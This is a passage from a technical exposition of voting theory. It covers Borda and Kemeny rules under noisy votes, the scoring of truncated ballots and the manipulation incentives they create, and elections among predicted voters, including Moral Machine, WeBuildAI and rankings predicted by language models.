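The Mallows model can also be used when the votes are known but the true ranking of the candidates is not. Condorcet suggested that such a ranking exists and that each vote is an imperfect attempt to report it. Suppose a voter compares every pair of candidates, gets each comparison right with probability *p* above one half, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. The resulting votes follow a Mallows model whose central ranking is the true ranking, with φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*. The aim is to find the candidate most likely to come first in the true ranking.

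If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a ranking σ after seeing the votes is proportional to φ^D(σ), where D(σ) is its total number of disagreements with the votes. The probability that a is best is therefore proportional to

L(a) = the sum of φ^D(σ) over all rankings σ that put a first.

When the votes are very noisy, φ is close to 1. Write φ = 1 − ε with ε small, so that φ^D(σ) is approximately 1 − εD(σ). There are (*m* − 1)! rankings with a first, which gives

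L(a) ≈ (*m* − 1)! × (1 − ε × the average of D(σ) over these rankings).

Every ranking in the sum puts a first, so among pairs that include a, it disagrees with a voter once for every candidate that voter ranks above a. Over *n* voters, these pairs add *n*(*m* − 1) − B(a) disagreements to the average, where B(a) is a's Borda total. Each pair of other candidates appears in each order in half of the rankings, so these pairs add the same amount to the average whichever candidate is first. L(a) is therefore largest for the candidate with the highest Borda total. If several candidates tie, smaller terms in the expansion decide between them.

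With little noise, φ is close to 0, and the rankings with the fewest disagreements, called Kemeny rankings, outweigh all others. The most probably best candidate is then one that comes first in a Kemeny ranking. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abc and two rank them bca. The Borda totals are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so b wins under Borda. The Kemeny ranking is abc, with four disagreements. The sums over the rankings that put each candidate first are φ⁴ + φ⁹ for a, φ⁵ + φ⁶ for b and φ¹⁰ + φ¹¹ for c, so a is the most probably best candidate when φ is close to 0.

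| Accuracy per comparison | φ | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The answer changes from a to b at φ ≈ 0.68, where voters get about 59 per cent of comparisons right. This threshold rises with the number of votes. With 50 votes in the same proportions, b is the most likely to be best only if φ is above 0.96, where voters get less than about 51 per cent of comparisons right. The result for noisy votes therefore supports the Borda rule only when voters do little better than guessing.

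Peyton Young examined both extremes in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988). Elkind and Shah write in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that his analysis relied on an example and appears flawed, because his calculations seem to treat the pairwise comparisons as independent even though a ranking cannot contain cycles. Ariel Procaccia, Sashank Reddi and Nisarg Shah corrected and extended it in 2012. They proved the results for both extremes and showed that finding the candidate most likely to be best is NP-hard in general. Elkind and Shah make a small mistake in saying that Borda and Kemeny winners always coincide with three candidates. In the five-vote election, the Borda winner is b and the Kemeny winner is a.

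Elkind and Shah also study a model that does allow cycles, both in the votes and in the truth. The best candidate is then one that truly beats every other, if there is one. The probability that this is a is proportional to the product, over all rivals y, of

1 / (1 + φ^(N(a, y) − N(y, a))),

where N(a, y) is the number of voters who prefer a to y. This is quick to compute for any φ, and for very noisy votes it again favours the Borda winner. With three candidates it gives the same answer as the model without cycles, because once one candidate beats the other two, the remaining comparison cannot complete a cycle.

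In practice nobody knows φ, so Elkind and Shah suggest listing every candidate that is most likely to be best for some value of φ. In their simulated elections, with five or seven voters and five or seven candidates, the list averaged fewer than 1.3 candidates and had only one in more than 80 per cent of cases. The votes came from a Mallows model with a single true ranking, so the simulations do not show how long the list would be if voters disagreed because they wanted different things.

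## Ballots that rank only the top few candidates

Many elections let voters rank a few favourites and stop. Even without a probability model of the voters, an organiser can count such ballots by deciding in advance how many points an unlisted candidate gets. That decision can change the winner. Suppose seven voters use the Borda rule to elect one of four candidates. Four of them list only a, and the other three rank b, c, d, a. The organiser could use any of three conventions:

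- Zero-fill gives listed candidates their usual Borda points and unlisted candidates nothing.
- Equal sharing also gives listed candidates their usual points, but divides the points for the remaining places equally among the unlisted ones. On a ballot that lists only a, the others share 2 + 1 + 0 points and get one each.
- Length scaling gives one point to the last listed candidate, two to the one above it, and so on, and nothing to unlisted candidates. First place is then worth one point on a ballot with one name and four points on a full ballot.

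| | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-fill | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | a |
| Equal sharing | 12 | 13 | 10 | 7 | b |
| Length scaling | 7 | 12 | 9 | 6 | b |

The three full ballots put b nine points ahead of a. Each of the four one-name ballots puts a ahead of b by three points under zero-fill, two under equal sharing and one under length scaling. To beat b, a needs a lead of more than 2.25 points from each one-name ballot, so it does so only under zero-fill.

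If all completions are equally likely, equal sharing elects the expected-score winner under every scoring rule. The unlisted candidates are then tied at the bottom of the ballot, so each one's expected points are the average for the remaining places. In the example, b is also the most probable winner. It wins or shares first place in 1,035 of the 1,296 possible completions of the four short ballots, compared with 433 for a.

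A fourth convention gives every unlisted candidate the points for the next free place, so b, c and d would each get two points from a ballot that lists only a. Under Borda, this next-place convention always elects the same candidate as length scaling. Here it gives each candidate five points more than length scaling does, for totals of 12, 17, 14 and 11. Adding the same number to every candidate's points on a ballot doesn't affect who wins, as Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) explain in *Voting with Partial Orders*.

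The name "modified Borda count" can refer to more than one of these rules. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, use it for zero-fill and call equal sharing the "average score modified Borda Count". Peter Emerson, whom they cite for the name, uses it for length scaling. In the election above, a wins under one of these three rules and b wins under the other two.

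### Reasons to shorten or lengthen a ballot

Suppose the four voters who listed only a actually rank the candidates a, b, c, d. If they all submit full ballots, b wins by 17 points to 12. If they list only a, the outcome depends on the convention:

- Under zero-fill, a wins by 12 to 9.
- Under equal sharing, b's lead shrinks from five points to one. With a fifth such voter, a would win by 15 to 14, although b would win by 19 to 15 on full ballots.
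- Under length scaling, b's lead stays at five points.

The truncation paradox occurs when voters get a result they prefer by submitting only the top part of their true ranking. Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect*, shows that the paradox cannot occur under the next-place convention, whatever the scoring rule. Shortening a ballot leaves the listed candidates' points unchanged and never lowers anyone else's. Suppose a voter who prefers x to the current winner w shortens their ballot. If x is still listed, x gains nothing. If x is no longer listed, neither is w, and both now get the same points from this ballot. Since the full ballot gave w no more points than x, w gains at least as much as x does, so x cannot overtake w.

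Kamwa finds that every scoring rule except plurality is open to the paradox under equal sharing. If every split of the votes among the six rankings is equally likely, then in elections with three candidates and many voters, the paradox is more likely under zero-fill than under equal sharing.

Length scaling creates the opposite incentive. Suppose the four voters have no opinion about b, c and d. Their one-name ballots carry little weight, and b wins by 12 to 7. If three of them instead write a, d, c, b and the fourth writes a, c, d, b, then a wins with 19 points, ahead of c with 18, d with 17 and b with 16. The voters gain by inventing preferences, which are then counted as real evidence about c and d.

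No convention removes both incentives under Borda. Suppose there are three candidates and the points for first, second and third place are 1, λ and 0, where λ is 1/2 for Borda. Let *t* be the lead that a ballot listing only *a* gives *a* over each of the others.

A full ballot ranking *a*, *b*, *c* puts *a* ahead of *b* by 1 − λ. Listing only *a* increases this lead if *t* is greater than 1 − λ. A voter who has no preference between *b* and *c* can instead rank *b* last, which makes the lead 1. This is better than listing only *a* if *t* is less than 1.

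| Convention | *t* | Can omitting true preferences help? | Can inventing preferences help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-fill | 1 | yes | no |
| Equal sharing | 1 − λ/2 | yes | yes |
| Next place | 1 − λ | no | yes |

Both incentives disappear only if *t* is at least 1 and at most 1 − λ, so λ must be 0, which is plurality.

In *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020) study a wider class of ballots. Voters can report any set of pairwise preferences that doesn't form a cycle, even if some comparisons implied by the others are missing. For example, a traveller might prefer a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer, and the city hotel to a mountain hotel in winter, but see no sense in comparing the seaside hotel with the mountain hotel. Voters can manipulate the result by omitting preferences, adding false ones, or reversing true ones.

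Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that no positional scoring rule prevents both omission and addition, or both omission and reversal. Some rules prevent omission alone, and some prevent addition and reversal together. One extension of Borda to these ballots gives a candidate one point for every candidate the voter reports as worse. On top-few ballots this is the same as zero-fill, and it too rewards omission, because a voter who wants a to win can take points from b alone by leaving out the comparisons that b wins. Plurality is no exception on these ballots, because they may not identify a single favourite.

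Some public elections use zero-fill even though it gives voters an incentive to shorten their ballots. According to Kamwa, Slovenia fills the parliamentary seats reserved for its Italian and Hungarian minorities using the Borda rule, with no points for candidates a voter leaves unranked. Under this rule, a would win if four voters listed only a and three ranked b, c, d, a. Kamwa reports that political elections in Kiribati also give unlisted candidates no points, while the Irish Green Party uses the next-place convention to elect its leader.

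### Four axioms and what they leave open

One could hope to settle the treatment of unlisted candidates by asking what a fair rule must do. For full rankings, four requirements single out the scoring rules:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which ballot. A committee whose chair has a casting vote violates this.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike. If every voter swaps a and b on their ballot, a must now win wherever b would have won before. A rule that keeps the incumbent unless a challenger gets two thirds of the votes violates this.
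- Reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together. If the north of a town elects a and the south has a tie between a and b, the whole town must elect a alone.
- Continuity: a large enough group outweighs a small one. If a village elects a, then enough villages that vote in exactly the same way must elect a together, even if one more person joins them and votes for b.

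John Smith and Peyton Young proved in the 1970s that a rule meets all four requirements exactly when it gives a fixed number of points for each place and elects the candidate with the highest total. Higher places don't have to earn more points. A rule that elects the candidate with the most last places also meets the requirements, so excluding it takes a further requirement.

Plurality with ties broken by Borda totals shows why continuity is needed. Suppose one voter ranks b, a, c and another ranks a, c, b. Candidates a and b tie on first places, and a wins by three Borda points to two. Candidate a wins however many such pairs of voters there are, but adding a single voter who ranks b first gives b the most first places and makes b the winner. According to *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997), the other three axioms alone allow exactly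 such composite rules, in which a second scoring rule breaks the first one's ties, a third breaks any that remain, and so on.

Ayadi and colleagues extend the theorem to elections in which every voter lists exactly *k* candidates. They turn a rule for such ballots into a rule for full rankings by ignoring everything below place *k*. If the original rule satisfies the four axioms, so does the new rule, which must therefore be a scoring rule. Since the new rule ignores the order of the places below *k*, it must give them all the same points. The axioms thus imply that all unlisted candidates get the same number of points from a ballot, but they don't determine that number.

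That number can decide the winner even when all ballots are equally long. Suppose seven voters each list two of four candidates. Four list a and then b, two list c and then b, and one lists d and then b. Candidate b beats a by 14 to 12 under zero-fill and by 14 to 13.5 under equal sharing. Under length scaling, which satisfies the axioms as the other two rules do, a beats b by 8 to 7.

The axioms constrain the points even less when ballots differ in form. Kruger and Terzopoulou prove the theorem for their acyclic ballots, and Endriss and Fioravanti for partial orders. In both cases, a candidate's points depend on its position within the pattern of comparisons on the ballot. Neutrality requires two ballots with the same pattern to be scored alike, but the axioms don't relate the points for different patterns. In the first seven-voter election, a ballot listing only a could give that candidate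 a lead of one point, three points or a hundred. A rule that ignored all one-name ballots would also satisfy the axioms.

Further axioms can narrow the choice. Endriss and Fioravanti add two to obtain rules that resemble plurality. The first requires that, when there is only one voter, the winners all be candidates to whom that voter prefers nobody. The second requires that a losing candidate still lose after more voters join, if none of the new voters has that candidate at the top. In 2014, John Cullinan, Samuel Hsiao and David Polett characterised a version of Borda that is the same as equal sharing on top-few ballots. It gives a candidate one point for every candidate below it and half a point for every candidate it is not compared with.

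One can also choose the points to maximize voters' total expected benefit. *Optimal Voting* extends a known result that this happens when the points for each place equal the average benefit a voter gets from the candidate in that place. If a voter's benefits from four candidates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the averages are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which have equal steps like Borda points. The same reasoning supports equal sharing. If the ballot has room for only one name, an unlisted candidate brings the voter an average benefit of (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, the same as the candidate in third place. If voters instead leave out only the candidates they dislike, the average benefit from an unlisted candidate is lower.

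### How often short ballots find the right winner

If a short ballot is only a substitute for a full one, we can judge a convention for scoring unranked candidates by how often it elects the candidate who would have won on full ballots. Ayadi and colleagues tested this by generating full rankings, keeping only the top *k* places and comparing the two winners. They used equal sharing for Borda and report that zero-fill gave very similar results.

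One experiment used rankings of seven candidates drawn from a Mallows model, with 1,000 simulated elections for each setting. The table shows how often the short ballots produced the same winner as Borda scoring of the full ballots.

| φ | 100 voters, one name | 100 voters, two names | 500 voters, one name | 500 voters, two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
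| 0.9 | 59% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| 1 | 43% | 58% | 40% | 58% |

With one name per ballot, every convention reduces to plurality, so these columns show how often the plurality and Borda winners coincide. When φ is below 1, the central ranking gives one candidate an advantage under both rules, and this advantage becomes clearer with more voters. When φ is 1, no candidate has an advantage, so chance decides the winner and adding voters doesn't make the two rules agree more often.

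Ballots need to rank more candidates when opinions vary widely, but can rank fewer when there are more voters. With φ = 0.9 and 1,000 voters, ballots had to list about 70 per cent of the candidates to identify the correct winner in all 1,000 simulated elections. With 2,000 voters, about 40 per cent was enough.

Ayadi and colleagues also sampled the Dublin North ballots that Lu and Boutilier used. In samples of 50 voters, ballots listing three of the twelve candidates gave the correct Borda winner about 75 per cent of the time, and larger samples did better. The harmonic rule, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive places, chose the same winner as it did from full ballots 92 per cent of the time. Cutting the ballots loses less of the information this rule uses, because its points are concentrated in the top places, but that doesn't make the rule better at finding the Borda winner.

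All these tests cut every voter's full ranking to the same length. An organiser can use them to predict what to expect from a ballot with a fixed number of places, but not what happens when voters choose how many candidates to rank. The Dublin North test also leaves out the large majority of voters there, who ranked only some of the candidates.

### Worst cases and random comparisons

In the worst case, short ballots can elect a very poor candidate. Suppose there are four candidates, each of four voters lists a different one, and the organiser breaks the tie in favour of a. The three voters who didn't list a might all rank it last, and the three who didn't list b might all rank it second. Then a wins with 3 Borda points, while b has 9.

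Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, prove how bad this can get in general. With *m* candidates and *k* names per ballot, the best possible method guarantees that the full-ballot winner has at most

*k*/(*m* − 1) + 2*m*(*m* − *k* − 1) / (*k*(2*m* − *k* − 1))

times the elected candidate's Borda score. For four candidates and one name, this is 3. With 50 candidates, the elected candidate is certain to have only 4 per cent of the winner's score if ballots have two names, and 17 per cent if they have eight. Ayadi and colleagues show that zero-fill achieves the best possible guarantee. Equal sharing is barely worse in this example.

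Bentert and Skowron also propose asking each voter to rank a few randomly chosen candidates. Two per voter are enough for Borda, because a candidate's Borda score counts the pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. The share of sampled comparisons it wins is therefore an unbiased estimate of that score, up to scale. This method doesn't work for plurality, because beating one or two random rivals doesn't show that a candidate is the voter's favourite.

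Suppose there are 21 candidates, each ballot names two, and a candidate wins half of its comparisons. Estimating that candidate's score to within 1 per cent, with a 0.001 probability of failure, takes about 1.1 million voters. Bentert and Skowron say that about 72,000 voters are enough to estimate a winner's score to within 1 per cent with a probability of failure below 0.001. That is much too few, because each candidate would take part in only about 6,900 comparisons, and the chance of an error above 1 per cent for a candidate that wins half of them would be about 40 per cent.

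Choosing a good candidate requires less precision. In simulations with 50 candidates, Bentert and Skowron asked each voter to rank two, five or eight candidates, which were either the voter's favourites or chosen at random. They varied the number of voters from 10 to 1,000, ran 500 elections for each setting, and measured the elected candidate's Borda score as a share of the highest Borda score of any candidate.

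Random selections did much better than top-few ballots when voters and candidates had positions on a line, and when the rankings came from a mixture of three Mallows models. A few hundred voters were usually enough for good results. On a line, a voter near one end lists only candidates near that end, so a top-few ballot gives no information about how that voter ranks the candidates in the centre, where the Borda winner usually is. A random selection often includes some of these central candidates.

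Top-few ballots did better both when all rankings were equally likely and when all rankings that fit a common left–right order of the candidates were equally likely. Equal sharing was slightly better than the two other methods Bentert and Skowron tried for these ballots, one of which was zero-fill. When all rankings are equally likely, however, the measure hardly separates good methods from bad ones, because with 1,000 voters the 50 candidates' Borda scores are so close that a winner drawn by lot would average about 96 per cent of the highest score.

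## Driverless-car dilemmas and food donations: elections among predicted voters

Even a short ballot requires voters to look at the candidates, which is impractical when a group faces new options several times a day or has only a fraction of a second to choose. The organiser can instead predict the votes by asking each person to choose between a few dozen pairs of options and fitting a model of that person's preferences to the answers. The models then rank whatever options come up later, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

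Suppose a charity must send a donation to one of three food pantries, P, Q and R. It has models of three people. Each model scores a pantry by its travel time *t*, in tens of minutes, and the local poverty rate *p*, in tens of per cent.

| | *t* | *p* | Volunteer: −3*t* + *p* | Pantry worker: −*t* + 4*p* | Employee: −2*t* + 3*p* | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
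| Q | 2 | 3 | −3 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 4 | −8 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The predicted rankings are PQR, RQP and QRP, so Q wins under the Borda rule. The three people need not have heard of these pantries, because the models use only the two facts about each pantry. The predicted rankings are complete, but they may differ from the ones these people would give themselves.

### 1.3 million models of what a car should do

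Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied this approach to a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, the visitor chooses which of two groups the car will sacrifice. The dataset has 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

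Twenty-three numbers describe each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, the number of characters of each of 20 types (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and the total number of characters.

The model fitted to each voter is called the Thurstone–Mosteller model. A person has a weight for each of the 23 numbers, and the weights form a vector β. The person's utility for an outcome *x* is the weighted sum β·*x* plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1/2. The noise in the difference between two utilities then has variance 1, so

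Pr(the person prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ(*u*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *u*. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weight vectors in advance. The car uses this average vector to pick the outcome with the highest weighted sum.

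Fourteen answers are too few to determine 23 weights. Usually some set of weights will agree with all of a person's answers, and doubling those weights makes the answers even more probable, so no best-fitting weights exist. Noothigattu and colleagues don't say how they dealt with this. It matters because averaging gives more influence to people with larger weights. If the pantry worker's weights were ten times as large, her ranking would stay the same and Borda would still choose Q, but the averaged model would choose R. Large weights show that a person's answers follow the features consistently, not that the person cares more about the outcome.

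Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may not be enough for accurate models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each model also uses other people's answers. This improved predictions of individual choices on the Moral Machine data. Sharing information this way also pulls the models of people with unusual views towards the average.

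### Why the averaged model agrees with Borda and Copeland

Noothigattu and colleagues treat the averaged model as a population of voters, in which the share of voters with a given ranking is the probability that the model produces it. They prove that the option with the highest weighted sum then wins, or ties for first, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in a ranking. These rules include every positional scoring rule, as well as Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most majority contests.

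Suppose option a has a higher weighted sum than option b. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, any ranking with a above b is more probable than the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Now group all rankings into pairs that differ only by this exchange. Under a scoring rule, each pair of rankings adds to a's lead over b

(the points for the higher place − the points for the lower place) × (the difference between the two probabilities),

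which is never negative. The same pairing shows that a beats every other option that b beats in a majority contest, and that a also beats b, so a has the higher Copeland score. Ping and Stoyanovich note the equivalence and regard the method as similar to their own, since both judge options by an average.

Under Borda and Copeland, the averaged model also makes consistent choices when the set of options changes, which Borda doesn't do in general. If half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v, then x beats y by 6 points to 5 for each pair of voters, one from each half. Without the losing options u and v, y beats x by 3 to 2. The averaged model gives each option a weighted sum that doesn't depend on the other options, so removing losers never changes the winner.

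All this holds only for the averaged model. When real voters disagree, plurality, Borda and Copeland can choose different winners, as they did in the earlier election with 21 voters. Averaging can even change the winner between two options. Suppose *x* has one unit more of some feature than *z*, and three people give this feature weights of −1, −1 and 3. The average weight is 1/3, so the averaged model chooses *x*. But the three people prefer *x* with probabilities of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.999, which average 0.44, so a vote among their separate models would favour *z*.

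### What the accuracy tests leave open

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often such reversals happen. They drew random rankings from the individual Moral Machine models, applied Borda to them, and compared the result with the averaged model's choice in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

The test of the individual models used 20 simulated voters, whose true weights were known, and five options. It compared the Borda winner under the true weights with the Borda winner under weights fitted to the voters' simulated answers.

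| | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Moral Machine has slightly more features than the table's second row and fewer than half as many comparisons per voter as its first column. It also has far more voters, which probably improves accuracy. Increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent for ten features and 30 comparisons.

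None of these percentages measures how often the system chooses what the website's visitors would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what 1.3 million people would decide in a new dilemma. The test on real data starts from the fitted models, so it could give 98 per cent even if those models predicted people badly. The simulated voters followed the Thurstone–Mosteller model exactly, but real people may not.

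The tests also don't show that the choices are morally right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone could know whether they are. It also reports Edmond Awad's statement that the website was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Awad worked on both projects. The website's visitors gave their opinions in a study, which is different from agreeing to let a model of them vote on who dies.

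Noothigattu and colleagues answer the moral objection by arguing that philosophers have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, so society's opinion is the best available approximation of them. They would use the predicted vote only if the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. Ethical principles could be added later, with the vote as a fallback for cases they don't decide. Their argument is a reason to consult public opinion, but it doesn't mean that the visitors consented.

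They also concede that the choice of features is contentious. The model can use a victim's gender or profession, which many people would not want to count, but has no data on how likely or severe the injuries are. They expect the choice of features to be a major problem for any machine-learning approach to ethical decisions.

### How much say a minority gets

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes up the danger that a majority's views will swamp everyone else's. A simple case shows how averaging treats a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of people share one weight vector and 30 per cent share another of the same length, and the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. The minority then wins a share of the disputed cases equal to

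(the angle between the average vector and the majority's vector) / (the angle between the two groups' vectors).

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share of the disputes, and it wins less as the groups disagree more. Still, it would win none if each two-option dilemma were decided by majority vote.

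Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of several models instead of a single average, mainly to improve accuracy. This would also keep the groups' views separate. But their theorem would no longer apply, so voting rules could again disagree, and someone would have to choose one.

### Donated food in Pittsburgh

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, lets people with a stake in a decision build the models that vote for them. They applied it to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries, should get each food donation. The voters were a few dozen people, including representatives of donors and recipient organisations, volunteers who deliver the food, and the charity's employees.

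According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, many participants answered as many as 100 pairwise comparisons. Models fitted to these answers predicted participants' choices between two organisations with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Participants could also write their own scoring rule instead. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. There is time to consult every model separately because allocating food is less urgent than steering a car whose brakes have failed.

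Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. They also found that the participatory process made decisions fairer and improved the distribution of donations. The process meets the objection about consent better than Moral Machine does, because participants knew what their models were for. But they approved the method rather than each decision, and a model fitted to last year's answers won't reflect changes in their views since then.

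A model that predicts 90 per cent of pairs correctly still makes many errors in a long ranking. With 300 organisations, it will misjudge about 30 of the 299 comparisons involving a typical organisation. How much these errors matter depends on the voting rule.

### Why Borda tolerates prediction errors

Kahng and colleagues looked for rules that are likely to pick the same winner from the predicted rankings as from the true ones. They assume that each predicted ranking comes from a Mallows model centered on that voter's true ranking. Their abstract states that Borda is robust to such errors and that no pairwise-majority consistent rule is. Pairwise-majority consistent rules, such as Copeland's, follow the majority contests whenever these put all the options in a consistent order.

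Suppose an election has three options, errors are independent between voters, and φ is 0.5 for everyone. As in the earlier example with this φ, a voter's true first, second and third choices average 10/7, 1 and 4/7 Borda points, instead of 2, 1 and 0. The errors reduce every expected Borda lead to 3/7 of its true size but never reverse it.

Now let 520 voters rank the options x, y, z and 480 rank them y, z, x.

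| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for x against y | 520 to 480 | 461 to 539 |
| Votes for x against z | 520 to 480 | 556 to 444 |
| Borda total of x | 1,040 | 1,017 |
| Borda total of y | 1,480 | 1,206 |
| Borda total of z | 480 | 777 |

On the true rankings, x wins both of its majority contests, but on the predicted rankings of these 1,000 voters it loses to y with a probability above 99 per cent, and more voters would raise that probability. The 520 voters who prefer x to y rank y immediately below x, and the model reverses neighbouring options with probability 1/3. The other 480 rank x two places below y, and the model reverses such a pair with probability only 5/21, so x loses more votes to these errors than y does.

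Borda elects y on the true rankings, and the chance that errors put x ahead of y is about one in a million. This resistance to errors is a reason to prefer Borda when votes are predicted, but it doesn't show that y is a better winner than x, which beats both rivals head-to-head on the true rankings.

Even under this error model, Borda can pick the wrong winner if the lead on the true rankings is very narrow, however many voters there are. With four options and φ = 0.5, the options truly ranked first to fourth receive on average 2.27, 1.76, 1.24 and 0.73 points. The gap between second and third place is slightly larger than the other two gaps, which can be enough to erase such a lead.

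The models must also be about equally accurate for everyone. Suppose 60 per cent of voters rank the options x, y, z and 40 per cent rank them y, x, z. On the true rankings, x wins under Borda. But if φ is 0.8 for the larger group and 0.5 for the smaller one, y has the higher expected total on the predicted rankings, because poor predictions reduce the larger group's influence to about a third of what it would be at φ = 0.5. A group whose preferences are hard to predict can therefore lose influence even if it is the majority.

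Finally, the models must not share the same errors. If none of the food models includes whether a pantry has a refrigerator, every predicted voter will overrate pantries without one when the donation is milk. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel out when they combine many people's models. That is reasonable if people make different mistakes, but adding voters doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share, just as it doesn't help when uncertain votes are correlated.

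### Rankings predicted by language models

A language model can rank options described in ordinary text, so nobody has to choose a list of features first. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies this for statements meant to find common ground on a political question. It builds on the Habermas machine, a 2024 system that helps groups agree on a statement. The Habermas machine uses predicted votes only to decide which statements reach the group's members. It generates 16 statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the winner. Once it has four winners, the members themselves rank these to choose the final statement.

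Chooi and colleagues used 100 synthetic personas as voters. Each persona is a short description of an invented American, such as a 72-year-old Catholic nurse from Missouri who collects vintage medical equipment. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view.

Getting usable rankings was difficult. When asked for a full ranking in one step, even the most capable models often listed the statements in the order they received them, or in reverse, whatever the persona. Asking for a score for each statement, with the model's reasoning effort set low, gave 100 different rankings for 100 personas, but these had a correlation of −0.987 with the order of presentation, so nearly all of them reversed that order with small variations. Asking about one pair at a time would have cost about $1,485 for the whole experiment.

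Chooi and colleagues instead asked for the ten best and ten worst statements, removed them, and repeated the question until none were left. This gave 98 different rankings that had almost no correlation with the order in which the statements were presented. The rankings still depended on the reasoning setting. With the same personas and statements, rankings from the low and medium settings had a correlation of 0.80.

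To evaluate new statements, Chooi and colleagues also needed a way to insert one into an existing ranking of 100. They compared four methods:

- showing the model all 100 statements and asking for the new one's position
- splitting the ranking into five blocks, asking for the position in each, and adding up the answers
- comparing the new statement with every other statement separately
- repeating the whole ranking procedure with the new statement included.

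The researchers tested each method 1,000 times by removing ten statements from each of 100 personas' rankings and checking whether the method put them back in the same place. The method that repeated the whole procedure came closest to the original positions at an acceptable cost.

This test measures whether the model is consistent with itself. The same model produced the original positions, and the best-performing method had an advantage because it was the one used to produce them. A method could score perfectly and still misjudge what people like the persona want. Testing for that would require the models to predict real people's rankings without having seen them.

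Chooi and colleagues also object to how the Habermas machine counts votes. It uses the Schulze rule, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so a slight majority can override a minority's strong objections. The developers of the Habermas machine found that minority opinions did influence the final statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that this was true only on average, and that a minority needs a guarantee in every case.

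The guarantee they propose gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30 per cent of voters can block a statement if there is a set of more than 70 per cent of the alternatives that they all prefer to it. A statement's critical ε is the amount by which the 70 per cent threshold, and the corresponding thresholds for groups of other sizes, would have to rise before no group could block it. A value of zero means that no group can block it at the current thresholds.

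In the experiments, each rule saw only 20 of the personas and 20 of the statements, and Chooi and colleagues then checked its choice against all 100 of each. On abortion, the most divisive topic, the average critical ε was:

| Method | Average critical ε |
|---|---|
| A rule designed to respect the vetoes | 0.0008 |
| Borda | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.0609 |

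Borda did best among the standard rules on all six topics, and Chooi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, including Polish local elections and Eurovision votes. They suggest Borda as a compromise that is easy to compute and explain. However, it can still elect a statement that a minority would have been entitled to block.

Shared errors become a greater concern when one language model predicts everybody's vote. Chooi and colleagues also asked a model to write a consensus statement on abortion without telling it anything about the voters. The average critical ε was 0.019 when all the voters were progressive personas, but 0.278 when they were all conservative, which was worse than picking an existing statement at random. The statements written without voter information therefore suited the progressive personas much better than the conservative ones. Giving the model descriptions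 of 20 of the conservative voters reduced their average to 0.107. The experiment cannot show whether the model also wrongly predicts how conservatives would rank the statements, because a language model produced those rankings too.

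## A reward model trained on pairwise choices ranks answers by Borda score

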